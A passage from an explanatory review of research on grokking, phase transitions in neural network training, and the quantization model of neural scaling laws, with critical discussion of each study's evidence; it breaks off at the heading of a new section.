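In the two-weight model, the change is easy to predict from the logarithm of a, which rises at a nearly constant rate of 2s from the first step, long before the loss changes noticeably. Mechanistic interpretability can investigate whether a real network contains such a quantity, and researchers have answered that question most fully for grokking.

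### Grokking from the inside

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 is 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, called epochs.

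They then worked out from the weights how the final network adds x and y. It treats the numbers as angles.

1. The embedding, the layer that turns each number into activations, represents x by cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. This places the 113 numbers around a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs by the rule cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy) and the corresponding rule for the sine. The two angles are now added.
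3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(x + y − c)). This score is 1, its maximum, when c is the correct sum modulo 113.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network instead adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values have equal weight, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

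The ablations strongly support this account. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. The network's last hidden layer has 512 neurons, but only ten directions in that space should matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among the 113 answers.

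Knowing the mechanism made it possible to follow it through training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorization.

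The run had three stages. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit was forming. The restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, but the training and test losses, which are the ones usually plotted, stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost the weights that stored memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell.

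Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, probably drives this change. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once both are present. Networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok at all without it or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still dropped sharply after some number of epochs. The delay and the abruptness are therefore separate, and competition with memorisation mainly explains the delay.

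The mechanism grows for thousands of epochs, and test accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only at the end of this process. This is good evidence that the network does not discover the algorithm all at once.

Finding a measure that changes smoothly does not rule out a phase transition, because every finite network that trains in small steps has such a measure, just as every finite magnet does. Nanda and colleagues also had to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to track. Their measures explain an abrupt change very well after it happens, but the researchers say they lack a general notion of criticality that would let them predict when it will come.

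### What a phase transition requires

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, use "phase transition" loosely, for any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. Their method searches for such shifts automatically by collecting the texts a model produces just below and just above a given value of the parameter, then calculating how well an ideal classifier could tell the two groups apart. This score is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap, and a peak in the score as the parameter varies marks a transition.

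The method finds real changes with very different causes. When a version of the Mistral model was asked whether a number is larger than 42, the measure peaked at 42, as it should for a model that can compare numbers. Models without instruction training showed no peak. When the prompt was a bare number, the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their software stores most numbers up to 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. Varying the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is, revealed peaks near 0.02 and 0.5 in a small Pythia model. During training, transitions occurred at different times for different prompts.

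This method is useful for finding abrupt changes without deciding beforehand what to look for. But it does not distinguish phase transitions in the physicist's sense, which are collective effects of many interacting parts, from changes caused by a threshold built into the question or the tokenizer.

The stricter definition rests on what happens as a system grows. Let m be the order parameter and M the size of the system. In many large systems, the probability of finding the value m has the form

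p(m) ∝ e^(−M F(m))

where F is a function that shifts as the control parameter changes but does not grow with M. The system is most likely to be found where F is lowest. Suppose that F has two separate minima and that one is lower by 0.01. The odds in its favour are e^(0.01M), which is 2.7 to 1 for M = 100 and more than 10^43 to 1 for M = 10,000. If the control parameter tips the balance slightly the other way, the small system shifts its odds a little, while the large one switches completely. In the infinite limit m jumps, which makes the transition first-order.

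In a second-order, or continuous, transition, the lowest point of F moves away from zero without a jump. A standard example is F(m) = rm² + m⁴, where r depends on the control parameter. The only minimum is at m = 0 when r is positive, but there are two minima, at m = ±√(−r/2), when r is negative. The order parameter grows gradually from zero, but its slope is infinite at r = 0, so no single smooth formula covers both sides.

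Anyone who claims a phase transition in a neural network therefore has to specify a size as well as the two parameters, and show that the change sharpens towards a fixed point as the size increases. A change that stays rounded however large the system becomes is called a crossover. Showing that a transition is first-order or second-order requires separate evidence.

A phase transition requires a singularity as well as an infinite limit. Shu and colleagues say that a model has "emergent intelligence" only if its performance approaches a definite limit as data, model size and training steps all go to infinity. A network whose loss falls smoothly to a fixed value as a power law would meet that condition without any abrupt change.

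### Theories that predict a transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents the best-known theory of grokking as a phase transition. In its main example, a two-layer network learns a target that depends on a single direction in the input space, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel add noise during training and train until the weights settle into a stable distribution, so that they can use the methods of statistical physics.

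The theory has one combined control parameter:

κ = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴ d h)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, h the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise level and σ_a² the typical size of the output weights. Below a critical value of about 30.2, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At that value, new minima appear near full overlap, as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then move to the new minima while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase, which is typical of first-order transitions, to droplets of water in vapour. With more data or less noise, all the neurons specialise.

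They tested the prediction with ensembles of 200 networks. Their smallest networks had 150 inputs, 700 hidden neurons and 3,000 training examples, for which κ reaches 30.2 at a noise level of 0.18. As they increased the width, inputs and data together, a sharp change in the cubic part of the output developed near that noise level. Few other studies specify both an order parameter and a control parameter and show that the change sharpens with size. The network also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas an infinitely wide network that learns no new features would need about half a million.

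The connection with grokking is weaker. The theory describes a network after training has settled, as a function of noise, data or width, and does not include training time as a variable. It also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, although they observe the gap in finite experiments. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations numerically, using a form of weight decay chosen for convenience, and compared the result with another researcher's experiments.

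These limits matter because other work relies on the theory. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats it as the strongest justification for calling abrupt changes in training phase transitions, and extends the idea to language models. That step needs its own argument, because a switch between networks trained to the end at different noise levels is a different event from a switch within one run. *Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* tries to connect the two by proposing that a network can stay trapped in an old minimum after a better one exists, until noise carries it over the barrier between them. This would explain the delay, but the evidence comes from linear networks.

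*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar theory for the first half of the induction circuit, the head that copies information from the previous token. The network has one attention layer and no causal mask, so each position can attend to every other. Its input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, and at each position it has to output the token before it. The paper describes the attention pattern with two numbers, one for how much the head attends to all positions equally and one for how much it attends to the previous position only. The control parameter is the number of training sequences.

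The theory predicts different kinds of transition for two types of attention. Ordinary transformers pass the attention scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. With softmax, F has two minima, one for uniform attention and one for copying. At about 300 training sequences, the copying minimum becomes the lower of the two, and the network switches to it. The loss drops discontinuously, as in a first-order transition.

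Linear attention has no softmax, so the attention weights can be negative. Reversing the sign of the whole attention pattern doesn't change what the network can do, because the output weights can reverse it back. With little data, the attention pattern is zero. With more data, it grows continuously and takes one sign or the other, much as a cooling magnet becomes magnetized in one direction. This breaks the sign symmetry and is the second-order transition, which leads to uniform attention. Copying then develops gradually, but this later change is only a crossover because the symmetry is already broken.

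Networks trained with the standard optimizer Adam followed the predicted curves closely, as did networks sampled by a method that matches the theory's assumptions more directly. The thresholds also changed with sequence length and vocabulary size as predicted. For softmax attention, the number of sequences needed grows roughly as L ln²(L). The agreement is less complete for linear attention. Lavie and colleagues put the second-order transition at about 23 sequences in their theoretical analysis but at about 100 when they describe the experiments. They also excluded linear-attention runs that got stuck in a local minimum, which they did not have to do for softmax.

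They conclude that copying in softmax networks appears without warning, so nobody could predict it from observable quantities. The results don't support so strong a claim, because the theory itself predicts the threshold from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the regularisation. The jump also appears in a comparison of networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how a single network changes during training. In grokking, much changes inside the network before the test loss moves. The theory does establish, at least for one layer and random tokens, that a small architectural choice can decide whether a mechanism appears suddenly or gradually.

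### A finite-size test of grokking

When a theory predicts a transition in an infinite network, the evidence for it still has to come from finite ones. Physicists measure systems of several sizes and check whether the results converge as a singularity would require. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to transformers that learn modular addition.

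For the size of the system they chose the modulus p, a prime number, which they varied from 53 to 397 while the architecture stayed the same. The control parameter was the fraction f of all pairs that the network saw in training. They based the order parameter on activations for unseen pairs, because they regard accuracy and loss as measures of the output and not of the network's internal state. It is

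m = log(variance along the top five directions / variance along all the others)

The value of m is high when the network has organised the numbers into a few regular patterns. Because m is measured inside the network, it also guards against sudden changes that come only from how answers are scored. For example, if each of the n tokens in an answer is independently correct with probability q, the whole answer is correct with probability q^n, which approaches a step at q = 1 as n grows.

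They trained 50 networks with different seeds for each combination of p and f. The change in m became steeper as p increased. Steepening alone doesn't prove much, so they also calculated a quantity based on Binder's cumulant, a standard tool in physics:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The brackets stand for averages over the seeds. At a continuous transition, the fluctuations of a small system and a large one differ only in scale, and the scale cancels in this ratio. The curves of U for different sizes should therefore cross at one value of the control parameter. In the first set of runs, they crossed near f = 0.39. In a second set, with larger primes and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed at about 0.42, and the spread of the crossing points fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

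The third check was how much m varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should level off as p grows in a crossover, but keep growing as a power of p at a true transition. The power law fitted better on the Akaike criterion, which compares the fit of rival formulas. Its advantage was 11.4 points in the first set of runs and 16.8 in the second, which corresponds to odds of about 4,400 to 1. But the power law was compared with only one formula for levelling off, and the second set covers just six primes.

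It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order. In the second set of runs, the lowest values of U became negative for the two largest primes, which suggests that it is. But at a first-order transition, some seeds should end up in the old state and others in the new one, giving two groups of values for m, and Bi and colleagues found only one group.

This is the most direct evidence so far that "phase transition" may be more than a metaphor for grokking, but it has weaknesses. p varies by less than a factor of ten, which is too little for reliable exponents. The result weakens if m uses the top ten directions instead of five. U also depends on where m is zero. Symmetry fixes that point for a magnet, but here m is zero by convention when the top five directions hold exactly half the variance. Bi and colleagues recognise that the usual symmetry is missing and argue that the crossings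 are still meaningful. It would be easy to check whether the crossings remain after adding a constant to m.

Bi and colleagues' result, if it holds up, is compatible with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues found. Nanda and colleagues followed one network during training, while Bi and colleagues compared the final states of networks trained on different fractions of the data. A mechanism can develop smoothly in every run even if the amount of data it needs to develop becomes sharply defined as the task grows. It is therefore reasonable to say that grokking is a phase transition as the training fraction changes, but calling the sudden rise in test accuracy within one run a phase transition needs a separate argument.

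No one has applied any of these tests to language models trained on ordinary text, and the main difficulty would be choosing the size variable. Bi and colleagues reject width, depth and parameter count because changing them produces a different class of model instead of a larger version of the same system. Rubin and colleagues increase the width, but also change the number of inputs, the amount of data and the scale of the output weights with it, by fixed rules. Studies of scaling laws vary N and D by other rules, chosen to save compute, so the language models they train are not necessarily a suitable series for testing for a phase transition.

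## Can many sudden steps add up to a smooth scaling law?

Scaling laws could be smooth even though abilities arrive abruptly if a network learns a very large number of separate things, each suddenly but at a different time, and the average loss hides the individual steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a model that also predicts the scaling laws' exponents.

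### The quantization hypothesis

The basic unit of the model is the quantum, an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. The word comes from Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. Michaud and colleagues make three conjectures:

1. A task such as predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
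2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. More parameters, data or training only take it further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

In symbols, the fraction of predictions that need the k-th most common quantum is

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where α is a positive number and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to one.

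Two simplifications lead from here to a scaling law. Each prediction depends on only one quantum, and learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on every prediction that needs it. If a network has learned the n most common quanta, its excess loss is Δ times the fraction of predictions that need one of the others:

L − E = Δ(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ Δ n^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The excess loss therefore falls as n^(−α).

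For example, when α = 1, the most common quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. After the network learns 10 quanta, the missing tail (the fraction of predictions whose quantum it still lacks) is about 5.8%. After 100 quanta, it is about 0.6%.

The steps disappear because each one is small compared with the remaining excess loss. After a network has learned n quanta, the next one removes roughly α/n of that loss. For α = 1, this is about 9% after 10 quanta and 1% after 100. On a graph that covers several orders of magnitude, steps of 1% look like a smooth line. The curve should still look jagged at the beginning, when the network has learned only a few quanta.

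Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which the effect of a quantum varies, because predictions that need a rarer quantum start from a higher loss, −log p_k. The excess loss then gains a term containing log n, so the curve is only approximately a power law.

### The exponents for parameters, data and compute

So far the law gives loss as a function of n, which nobody can measure directly in a language model. Relating loss to each resource requires a further assumption. For parameters, the assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of them. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its parameter count N, and the scaling exponent for parameters is α.

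For data, it assumes that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about Dp_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the last quantum the network learns, the n-th, satisfies Dp_n = τ. This gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and a data scaling exponent of α/(1+α). With α = 1 and τ = 100, the network needs about 16,000 examples in total to learn the tenth quantum and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth, which is a hundred times rarer.

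*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) adds an exponent for compute. The best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train the network just long enough to learn as many quanta as it can hold.

| Scarce resource | Assumption | Excess loss falls as | Cost of ten times more quanta if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Every quantum takes up equally many parameters | N^(−α) | 10 times |
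| Data, D | Every quantum needs equally many examples | D^(−α/(1+α)) | 100 times |
| Steps, S | The steps needed for a quantum are proportional to 1/p_k | S^(−α/(1+α)) | 100 times |
| Compute, C | Parameters and steps grow together in the best proportion | C^(−α/(2+α)) | 1,000 times |

The compute exponent agrees with the Chinchilla formula ab/(a+b) if a = α and b = α/(1+α). The model also predicts that the two Chinchilla exponents satisfy b = a/(1+a), which can be checked without knowing α. If a skill's frequency p_k in the training text were known, the formula D = τ/p_k would predict the amount of data at which the skill appears.

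A weakness of the derivation is that it assumes a power law in the frequencies of skills to produce one in the loss, so someone still has to measure those frequencies separately. The model also treats parameters and data as independent limits, so only the scarcer one matters at any time, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds their effects. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks in practice learn more from the same data, which the model leaves out.

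### Parity tasks with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to test the mechanism where they knew the skills. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it determines which three task bits the network has to compute the parity of. This gives 500 subtasks, and the network has to learn the right three bits for each from examples. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4.

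In one experiment, researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on many subtasks. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each. The networks generally learned common subtasks first. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in parameters, steps and data. Many sudden steps can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law, at least when the data have the right structure.

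The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the model predicts 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time than expected. This raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap. In an infinite list, the subtasks after the 500th would make up about 40% of the tail that remains after the first 50. A list that stops at 500 lacks them, so the loss falls faster towards the end.

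The data exponent was also too high when α was small. However, the number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)) when the count included subtasks the network learned after its average test loss had passed its minimum. The theory therefore predicted the number of subtasks learned better than the loss. The parameter exponent was somewhat below α for small α and above it for large α.

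### An exactly solvable version

The assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k follows from a model by Nam and colleagues. They give each subtask its own function g_k, which is +1 or −1 depending on the parity when an input belongs to subtask k, and 0 for every other input. The model's output is the sum of u_k v_k g_k over all subtasks. Each skill therefore has its own copy of the two-weight network from the previous section, and the copies don't interfere because only one g_k is non-zero for any given input. Every skill follows that network's S-curve, stretched in time by 1/p_k, which is proportional to k^(1+α). The network can finish learning each of the first few skills before the next begins. Later rises overlap more and more, because the time each one takes grows as k^(1+α) while the interval between neighbouring skills grows only as k^α.

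The overlap doesn't change the exponent. The derivation in Nam and colleagues requires only that the loss on skill k depends on time through the product p_k t. Any such curve that falls to zero fast enough gives the same exponent, α/(1+α), even an exponential decay such as e^(−p_k t), which has no sudden drop. A smooth scaling law with the predicted exponent is therefore no evidence that the network learns in steps, and evidence for steps has to come from looking at skills individually.

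In this model the functions g_k are built in, but a real network has to learn them. To account for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant each for training time, data and width, and fitted the constants to two-layer networks trained on a single subtask. Learning was 22 times slower than with the functions built in, and a skill required about 800 examples or four hidden neurons. They then applied the same constants to networks trained on five subtasks with α = 0.6, where the most common subtask appeared 13 times as often as the rarest. The model predicted well when each skill would emerge as training time, data or width increased. In a small transformer, the time at which the kth skill appeared also grew as k^(1+α).

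This is a real prediction, since the constants came from separate training runs. But the test covered only five skills, and the theory is about long lists. The networks also differed from the model. They took longer to perfect each skill, because several neurons contributed to each one and some of them learned slowly. When neurons were scarce, results varied widely between runs, and some networks learned a rare subtask while missing a more common one, so even in this simple setting networks only tend to follow the order of the list.

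### Skills that compete for updates

Learning time is proportional to 1/p_k only if the weights move in proportion to the gradient, as they do in plain gradient descent. But researchers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that this rescaling can change the scaling exponent for training steps.

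Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one, and then needed far less time than the tenfold difference would suggest. They call this the Domino effect. It is easiest to understand with SignGD, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first, the common task has the larger gradient, which sets the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient vanishes. The rarer task's small gradient then sets the direction of steps that are still the same size, so learning the rarer task takes no longer than learning the common one did.

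In the Domino model, the extreme case, the network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to S, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α). In the quantization model, the network learns skills in parallel, each at a speed proportional to its frequency, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times as many steps in the Domino model and a hundred times as many in the quantization model. In both models, the network learns more frequent skills first.

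The Domino model assumes that each skill is much more frequent than the next, which a power law satisfies only at the start of the list. With α = 1, the second skill is a quarter as frequent as the first, but the 101st is 98% as frequent as the 100th. Liu and colleagues also have a more general version, the Resource model. If u_k is the part of skill k that the network has not yet learned and η is the learning rate, then

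du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (Σ_j p_j u_j + w)

The skills share a fixed amount of movement in proportion to p_k u_k, and the constant w represents movement wasted on noise. Solving the equation gives u_k = e^(−p_k x), where x measures overall progress and is related to time by

t = (1/η) [Σ_j (1 − e^(−p_j x)) + wx]

For a long list with power-law frequencies, this formula gives both exponents. The sum is roughly the number of skills learned so far, and it grows as x^(1/(1+α)). While the sum is the larger term, the number of skills grows in proportion to time, which gives the Domino exponent α without requiring skills to be learned in strict sequence. The term wx grows faster, so if w stays constant, wx eventually becomes larger than the sum and the exponent falls to α/(1+α). In practice w may not stay constant, since Liu and colleagues found that it depends on the learning rate, the noise and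 the batch size.

Their measurements on multitask sparse parity fit this intermediate account. With the best-performing Adam settings, the exponents mostly lay between the two predictions and matched neither exactly. For language models, the Chinchilla study found a ≈ 0.34, for which the quantization model predicts b ≈ 0.25 and the Domino model predicts b ≈ 0.34. The published value of b was 0.28, but a later replication that refitted the same data got 0.37. These two fits differ too much to support one model over the other.

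### Skills that build on one another

The skills in the Domino model compete, but none depends on another. Liu and colleagues tested dependence separately, with three equally frequent tasks on a string of 32 bits. The tasks were to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four bits. The network learned the four-bit parity right after the two shorter ones. When they replaced it with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later, so knowing the two short parities had evidently helped.

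Dependencies between skills are a problem for the second conjecture, because frequency alone no longer determines the order in which the network learns them. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain in which each skill requires the one before it, with the rarest skill first and the most frequent last. The excess loss then no longer comes only from the least frequent skills, because a common skill can remain unlearned when the network lacks a rare prerequisite. Learning a prerequisite may also reduce the loss very little until the network learns a skill that uses it. Michaud and colleagues had already listed the assumption that skills are independent as a limitation of their model, and suggested a hierarchy of dependencies as an alternative.

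Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a September 2026 paper from the AI company Sakana AI, developed that alternative. They start from a single step of gradient descent. Let p be the demand for a skill, meaning the fraction of examples that require it. Those examples push the weights in the direction that builds the skill, with average strength s, so a step with learning rate η advances the skill by about ηps. If the skill is reliable after a total advance of d, the time to learn it is

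T ≈ d/(ηps) = κ/(ηp), with κ = d/s

They call κ the conditional complexity because both d and s depend on what the network already knows. For example, a network that can square numbers can learn x⁸ much more easily. A skill's priority is p/κ, and the network should next learn the available skill with the highest priority.

Suppose skill A has a demand of 0.1 and a complexity of 1. Skill B has a demand of 0.3 and a complexity that drops from 6 to 1 once the network has learned A. Dividing demand by complexity gives initial priorities of 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B, so the network learns A first although B is three times as common. B's priority then rises to 0.3. The quantization model is the special case in which every skill has the same complexity at all times. The rule assumes plain gradient descent, so it leaves out the competition for updates that causes the Domino effect.

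Some skills may be impossible to learn before others, and these prerequisites form a partial order. If A must precede B and B must precede C, then A must precede C, but many pairs of skills have no fixed order. Minniti and colleagues derive the scaling law from the shape of this order. Let W(d) be the number of skills up to depth d (d now counts levels of prerequisites) and p(d) the typical demand at that depth. They assume that

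p(d) ∝ W(d)^(−(1+α))

A skill at depth d has rank of about W(d) in the list, so this gives p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Neither quantity needs to be a power law in depth. For example, both are exponential in a tree where every skill leads to ρ others and demand falls by a factor of β per level, and 1 + α = log β / log ρ. For ρ = 2 and β = 2.38, α is 0.25.

The tree also limits the problems caused by dependence between skills. If every prediction that uses a skill also uses its prerequisites, no prerequisite can have a lower demand than the skills built on it. The condition on p(d) and W(d) is still a power law between demand and rank, stated in terms of depth, but it suggests that the exponent may come from how fast skills branch and how fast demand for them falls. The paper gives a plausible example for language, in which identifying a noun phrase is near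 the root and debugging a particular kind of loop is far from it, but it doesn't measure either rate in text.

The resource exponents can also vary. If the parameters needed for the k-th skill grow as k^δ, the parameter exponent is α/(1+δ). If the examples needed grow as k^ε, the data exponent is α/(1+α+ε). With α = 1, raising δ and ε from 0 to 1 lowers the parameter exponent from 1 to 1/2 and the data exponent from 1/2 to 1/3. Letting these requirements grow is more realistic, since specialised skills may well be harder, but unless someone measures δ and ε separately, they can be adjusted to remove almost any disagreement with the data. Minniti and colleagues set both to zero for their tests.

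### Hierarchical parity

These tests use a task called hierarchical sparse parity, which arranges parities in trees. Every node has its own two-bit parity. At a root, that parity is the answer. At every other node, the answer is 0 if the node's own parity and its parent's answer are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation, called NAND, makes the order of composition matter, because moving a parity to a different level generally changes the answer. The network receives the bits, a label for the node and the correct answer, but not the tree.

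In a version without a hierarchy, the loss on each of 64 tasks dropped suddenly, while the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's drop. Another run included tasks that combine two parities with a NAND. If a network has learned only one of the parities, the output is certain when that parity is 0 but equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1, so the average loss should be exactly half a bit. On the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the loss stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the other parity. This was a single run, but the theory gave the height of the plateau in advance.

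The evidence for prerequisites is weaker. When questions about child nodes were 1.1 times as common in the training data as questions about their parents, the networks always learned the parent first. At a ratio of 5, they learned the child first in 73 of 96 cases, which means they could compute its answer directly. In a deeper tree of 60 nodes, frequency alone explained 91% of the variation in log learning time, and each extra level added about 14% to the learning time. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that depth slows learning but doesn't impose a strict order. The partial order therefore depends on the data as well as the task, which makes it harder to determine before training.

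Minniti and colleagues got good scaling results for parameters. Using networks of ten widths and trees built to have α = 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, they measured exponents of 0.203, 0.259 and 0.320, which differ from the predictions by 1.4% to 5.7%. But the points scatter noticeably around the fitted lines. Some of the networks trained with α = 0.34 also became unstable late in training, and the team chose the checkpoints for that curve after seeing the problem. They say a replication should fix the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance.

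The exponents for data were 9.9% to 26.7% away from the predictions, and even this agreement depends on where the fit begins and ends. The loss had a plateau at each end of training, so they fitted only the middle part. They then split that part in two and fitted the halves separately:

| α | Predicted data exponent | Whole fit | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
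| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

For α = 0.34, the slope in the earlier half is nearly four times the slope in the later half, so the overall fit averages over a curve that keeps bending. The amount of data only about doubles within each half, which is too little to establish a power law. Minniti and colleagues also acknowledge that a scaling curve alone cannot show that a hierarchy of skills produced it. They set the frequencies and the tree themselves in these experiments, but for a language model someone would first have to find the skills.

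## Can discrete units of skill be found in language models?

Outside the parity tasks, researchers have looked for evidence of quanta in the gradients of single predictions, in how losses change during training, in the order in which models pass a fixed set of tests, and in the full training history of a very small network.

### Clustering predictions by their gradients

If two predictions rely on the same part of a network, the gradients of their losses should be large in the same weights and point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to search for quanta in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary.

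1. They took 10,000 tokens of ordinary text on which the model's loss was below 0.1, meaning that it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it to find.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient with respect to the attention and MLP weights and scaled it to length one.
3. They compared every pair of gradients by the angle θ between them, using the similarity 1 − θ/π. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, ½ for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
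4. They divided the tokens into a chosen number of groups by spectral clustering, a method that looks for groups with strong similarities inside them and weak ones between them.

Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters made sense. In most of them the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. A few were more abstract. In one, the model predicted different numbers, but always by continuing a numerical sequence. For a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the clusters included predictions of the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later" and of nouns the story had already mentioned.

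Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text, which a model can predict by copying. Such tokens are very common, and in early trials the method had trouble grouping them. Researchers understand the circuit for copying better than any other, so copying would have been the natural test of whether a cluster of predictions corresponds to a circuit.

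### Cluster sizes and the scaling exponent

If each cluster is a quantum, its size is an estimate of how often that quantum is needed for prediction. On logarithmic axes, a plot of cluster size against rank should be a straight line with slope −(1+α). Michaud and colleagues took α from the scaling law for six Pythia models, whose mean loss fell as N^(−0.083), so they expected a slope of −1.08. They excluded a seventh model, with 6.4 billion parameters, which did not fit the trend. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters, they tried many and measured a slope of −1.24 along the outer edge of all the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000.

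They called the match tentative because they estimated the uncertainty of the slope to be at least 0.2. On multitask sparse parity, the method gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. In simulations with artificial gradients, the errors were around 0.2. Some of the language model's curves also didn't look like clean power laws.

An error of 0.2 is small compared with 1.24 but large compared with α, which could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Values in that range imply very different lists of skills. At α = 0.083, about 54% of all predictions would need a quantum beyond the thousandth, while at α = 0.24 only about 17% would. The measurement is therefore compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

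It is also unclear which exponent the slope should match. The exponent 0.083 describes the mean loss, apparently without subtracting the irreducible loss E, whereas α in the quantization model describes the excess loss. The Chinchilla formula includes E, and its exponent of about 0.34 implies a slope of −1.34. The measured slope is slightly closer to −1.34 than to −1.08, although the Chinchilla fit comes from different models and different text.

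The clusters and the scaling law also depend on largely different tokens. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with individual losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 7 nats), but the clustering covers only tokens with losses below 0.1 nats. It therefore finds skills that the smallest model already has, rather than the further gains in larger models that the scaling law describes.

Finally, the clustering assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, like traits that depend on a single gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. When they followed single tokens through the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it fell at several, and they interpret these tokens as polygenic. But they also say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns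 is discrete underneath, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per model size. The polygenic reading is hard to refute from loss curves alone, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve.

### Jumps hidden in the average

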